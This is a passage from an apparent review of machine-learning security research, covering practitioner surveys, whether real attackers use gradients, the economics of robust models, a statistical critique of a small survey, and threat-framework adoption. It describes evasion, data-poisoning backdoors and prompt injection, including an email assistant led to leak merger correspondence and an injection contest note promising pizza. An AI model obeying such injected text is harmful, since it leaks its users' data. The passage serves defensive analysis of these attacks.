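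For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 people about what keeps companies from defending their models. According to Kakkad and colleagues' summary, one major obstacle was that practitioners had little exposure to the attacks or to tools for dealing with them. Judging by the quotation in the title, another likely obstacle is that people who build models may regard security as another team's job. Bieringer also found this in interviews, and a better taxonomy won't change it if only the security team reads it.

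### What can an outsider reach?

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what people outside their company could see or change, and compared the answers with what attackers would need to carry out the attacks described in the research literature.

| Attack | What the outsider needs | Respondents whose systems allow it |
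|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | To submit inputs and see inside the model | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | To submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Backdoor | To change training data and later submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Model theft | To submit inputs and see the answers | 35.3% |

Every attack in the study was possible somewhere, but researchers tended to assume attackers had more access than they usually do. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, yet nearly three-quarters of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data. Many of these respondents' companies still used some public data, and 48% of all respondents fine-tuned models that someone else had trained. An attacker could therefore tamper with data or models before a company obtained them, which supports NIST's decision to treat supply-chain attacks separately.

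Most of the black-box evasion methods in the comparison need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and they would have enough on roughly a quarter of respondents' systems. Counting only the 4.8% of respondents who set a limit in that range overstates the mismatch between the methods and these systems, because another 24% had a higher limit or none.

The survey found no link between respondents' knowledge of AI security and how much access they gave outsiders. People who know about attacks may worry more and write more plans, as the 2022 survey found, without making their models any less exposed. Commercial needs probably matter more, since a company that sells access to a model has to let customers query it. Because the researchers ran 56 tests, they used a strict significance threshold (p < 0.0009) and could have missed a modest link.

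These figures are self-reported by practitioners, and about a quarter of respondents skipped at least one of the main questions on access. The survey also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it provides little information about a company that buys an email assistant, where any stranger can submit an input by sending a message.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

At a seminar on machine-learning security in July 2022, people from industry repeatedly told researchers that real attackers guess. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) developed this point into a criticism of much of the field in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Many published attacks depend on gradients, which show what small changes to an input would most affect a model's answer. The paper argues that actual attackers use simpler methods, and that security teams have sensibly given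 defences against the sophisticated ones a low priority.

Apruzzese and colleagues, who also ran the study of cropped and blurred phishing pages described in the first section, searched the AI Incident Database and found no case that involved gradients. They also described Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block high-volume attacks, and the system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer can't get hundreds of quick answers to use in refining a message.

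They also complain that researchers measure the wrong things when judging how hard an attack is. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of the field, and an attacker short of time might well prefer the third-place team's approach. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

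There is good evidence that attackers use simple tricks, but weaker evidence that they don't use gradients. Incident databases rarely record how an attacker made an input. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely. The presentation of the paper includes the admission "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same claim about software that detects network intrusions, but adds little support because it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for it.

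Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the argument about costs into a formula. Suppose a model has accuracy *A*, a share *p* of its inputs are attacks, and a successful attack costs *r* times as much as an ordinary mistake. They assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, while a robust model handles attacks as well as any other input but loses *z* in accuracy. Leaving aside the cost of training, their break-even condition can be written as

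*z* = *r p A* / (1 − *p* + *r p*).

If a model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks and costs are equal, a robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Robust models usually lose more than that, and training them can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power. Raff and colleagues therefore advise most companies not to build them and to look for safeguards elsewhere in the system.

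The result depends heavily on *r*. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss rises to 8.7 points, and at 100 times it rises to about 48. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudster moves a loan out of legal reach. The leaked merger correspondence is clearly more like that case than like a clumsy summary. But nobody sells a language model that resists every injection, so their advice to change the surrounding system is still right for the company with the email assistant.

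Researchers can reply that they have to work on attacks before criminals do. Criminals use the cheapest method that works, and once defenders block it, they have reason to switch to the next cheapest. Good defences take years to develop, so waiting for incidents would leave defenders unprepared. Even Raff and colleagues accept that laboratory threat models are separately useful for showing what machine-learning models can and can't withstand.

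*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) gives a technical version of this reply. An attacker without gradients could try random changes, keep the best one and repeat. On this view, gradients only speed up the search for weaknesses that already exist. The paper assumes, but doesn't observe, that attackers would work like this. The assumption is reasonable for a program that can be copied and tested offline, but less convincing for Facebook's spam filter.

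Anticipating attacks also helps only if the tests are good. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that a decade of work on robustness produced many defences that only seemed effective, and that research on language models may repeat the mistake. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences in the same year, which suggests that the mistake is already being repeated.

Prompt injection offers evidence for both sides. It fits Apruzzese's picture of the attacker, because the friendly note in the LLMail-Inject contest that promised pizza and beer required no mathematics. But it also supports anticipating attacks, since researchers found the Copilot flaw before any known attack on a customer. If Microsoft had waited for evidence of real attacks, Copilot would have stayed vulnerable.

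The argument that people won't bother with laborious attacks is also much weaker if software can search for a working injection with almost no human effort. Companies should still deal with easy, common attacks first, but more attacks are becoming easy.

### Twelve professionals and six tests

Kakkad and colleagues published the most recent of the six studies, a survey of 12 professionals, in February 2026. They linked concern about attacks to a background in security but not to one in machine learning, a claim their data don't support.

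They used Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The test is supposed to add up the probabilities of every possible table of results that is at least as unlikely as the one observed. Their appendix calculates only the probability of the observed table, which is always smaller or equal and can make an ordinary result look remarkable. Doing the full sum on their own counts gives very different figures:

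| Background | Published figure | Full exact test |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience in security | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.73 |

The summary table identifies the questions only by number, so experience and education are easy to confuse. The questionnaire shows that 0.017 is the result for experience and 0.035 is the result for education. None of the table's three results is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

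According to both the text and the summary table, education was linked to concern about privacy and work experience wasn't. But the formula in the appendix gives 0.18 for education, not 0.001, so the claim about education seems to come from an arithmetic error.

Even the direction of the main result is doubtful. Three of the five people without a security education chose "extremely relevant", compared with one of the seven with a security education. It is also unclear what they were rating, because the question cited in the paper is whether machine learning is essential in today's computing, while the answer options match a different question, about the relevance of security to machine learning.

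Even with better arithmetic, the study would be too small to be reliable, since a single person was more than 8% of the sample. Six independent tests at the 5% level also have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁶). The participants came from a women's cybersecurity conference and one university's alumni network. The 2022 survey of 139 people is much better evidence that knowledge and concern go together, though it measured knowledge of these particular attacks, not general background in security.

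### Training people together

In a capture-the-flag exercise, participants break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Kakkad and colleagues built two such challenges around machine learning and tried them on 15 students. In the harder one, students had to corrupt the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it mistook one cookie for another product. Students had 15 minutes for each challenge. Twelve solved the easier one, and nobody solved the harder one.

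After the exercise, more of the students disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. The researchers recorded that opinion but didn't test what anyone had learned. Ten of the 15 students already specialised in information security and only two in AI, so the exercise shows even less about teaching security to people who build models. Larger contests such as LLMail-Inject have produced valuable data on attacks, but their organisers set out to measure attacks and defences, not what contestants learned.

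Some of the 12 professionals in Kakkad's survey recommended technical training for machine-learning engineers. One suggested "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together, and another wanted companies to hire attackers to use their systems in unintended ways. These are sensible ideas, but nobody seems to have compared a red team from several professions with one from a single profession. The comparison wouldn't be difficult, since both teams could attack copies of the same assistant for the same number of hours.

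The best-known precedent comes from ordinary software. After a computer worm spread through Microsoft's web server software in 2001, the company stopped developing new software for two months in 2002 and paired security experts with developers to fix known flaws. Its secure development process grew out of that work. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues write that reported vulnerabilities then fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of the SQL Server database.

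Those are large falls, but Microsoft was describing its own programme, and much else changed between the versions. The developers could also fix many of the flaws by correcting code, but a mixed team couldn't fix prompt injection that way.

### Adoption and effect

None of the six studies measured how many organisations use the NIST taxonomy, ATLAS or the OWASP lists. The first came too early to do so, and the later ones asked about other things. Kakkad and colleagues asked how people keep up with threats. Seven of the 12 participants said they did so actively, and the sources they named included social media, blogs, online courses, news bulletins and research papers. No framework appears among the paper's categories of sources. But the sample is tiny, and someone who reads a blog post about the OWASP list would be counted under blogs.

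There is plenty of evidence that the frameworks have some users. OpenClaw's developers based their draft threat model on ATLAS, and the ETSI standard refers to ATLAS and OWASP's AI Exchange throughout. But these examples come from people who write security documents, and they don't show whether ordinary companies use the frameworks. Membership figures don't show this either, since OWASP's 30,000 LinkedIn members could include thousands who have never opened the list.

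A reliable survey of adoption would also have to define "use". A company might cite the OWASP list in a policy or label its incidents with ATLAS techniques. It might also remove an assistant's permission to send email after reading either document, which is the only one of these uses that would have stopped the merger email.

No published study appears to have tested whether using any of these documents reduces incidents or improves threat models. The closest evidence is the link between knowledge and safeguards in the 2022 survey, and Farinha's experiment, in which a coding agent wrote safer software when given security requirements. But the survey didn't cover which documents people had read, and the experiment didn't involve human developers or any of the main frameworks.

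Incident counts would be an awkward measure in any case, because a company that adopts ATLAS may start detecting attacks it used to miss, so its count could rise even if the framework was helping. Threat models would be easier to study. Researchers could give several dozen development teams the same description of an email assistant with known weaknesses, and randomly assign each team to work with ATLAS, the OWASP list or neither. Assessors who didn't know which document each team had used could count the weaknesses each team found and check whether any team had proposed blocking the send-mail tool.
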